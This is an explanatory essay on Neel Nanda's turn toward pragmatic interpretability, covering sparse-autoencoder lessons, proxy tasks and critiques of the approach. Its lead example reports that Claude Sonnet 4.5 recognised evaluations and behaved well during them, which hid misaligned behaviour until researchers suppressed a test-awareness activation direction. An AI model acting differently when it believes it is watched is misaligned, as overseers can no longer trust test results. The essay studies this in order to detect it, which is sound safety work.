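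In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for trying simple methods before complicated ones. His main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8%. The researchers still did not know how the model detected tests, but they had learned that the original result was wrong. The true rate may have been even higher than 8%, because they had only partly suppressed the model's awareness.

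The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the group spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders could rebuild activations, without learning whether this made a model any easier to understand. It learned more by testing specific predictions that could fail. For example, the researchers expected a classifier built from an autoencoder's features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The group now recommends that every project include a "proxy task" with a measurable result, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Finding a hidden goal is a known-answer test that is much closer to the real problem than finding a planted adder.

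Nanda's pessimism about the original goal seems to have varied. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version was probably dead. The December post is more cautious, describing near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach but not ruling out that more time and money could achieve it. It also does not call for everyone working on it to stop.

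Some readers thought the new policy would discourage discoveries. One commenter objected that scientists can rarely say in advance what a breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin would have failed any test of near-term usefulness. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique circulating by June 2026, focuses on how methods are scored. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that treat a model as a black box, so if both compete on the same task, the methods that win on it survive, whether or not they produce any understanding. It advises researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

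That criticism is stronger for some proxy tasks than for others. A black-box method can outperform other methods at detecting harmful requests, as simple baselines outperformed DeepMind's autoencoders, without showing how the model works. A goal that a model has learned to conceal in conversation is harder to find from the outside, so a method that finds it by examining the model's activations probably reveals something about the mechanism.
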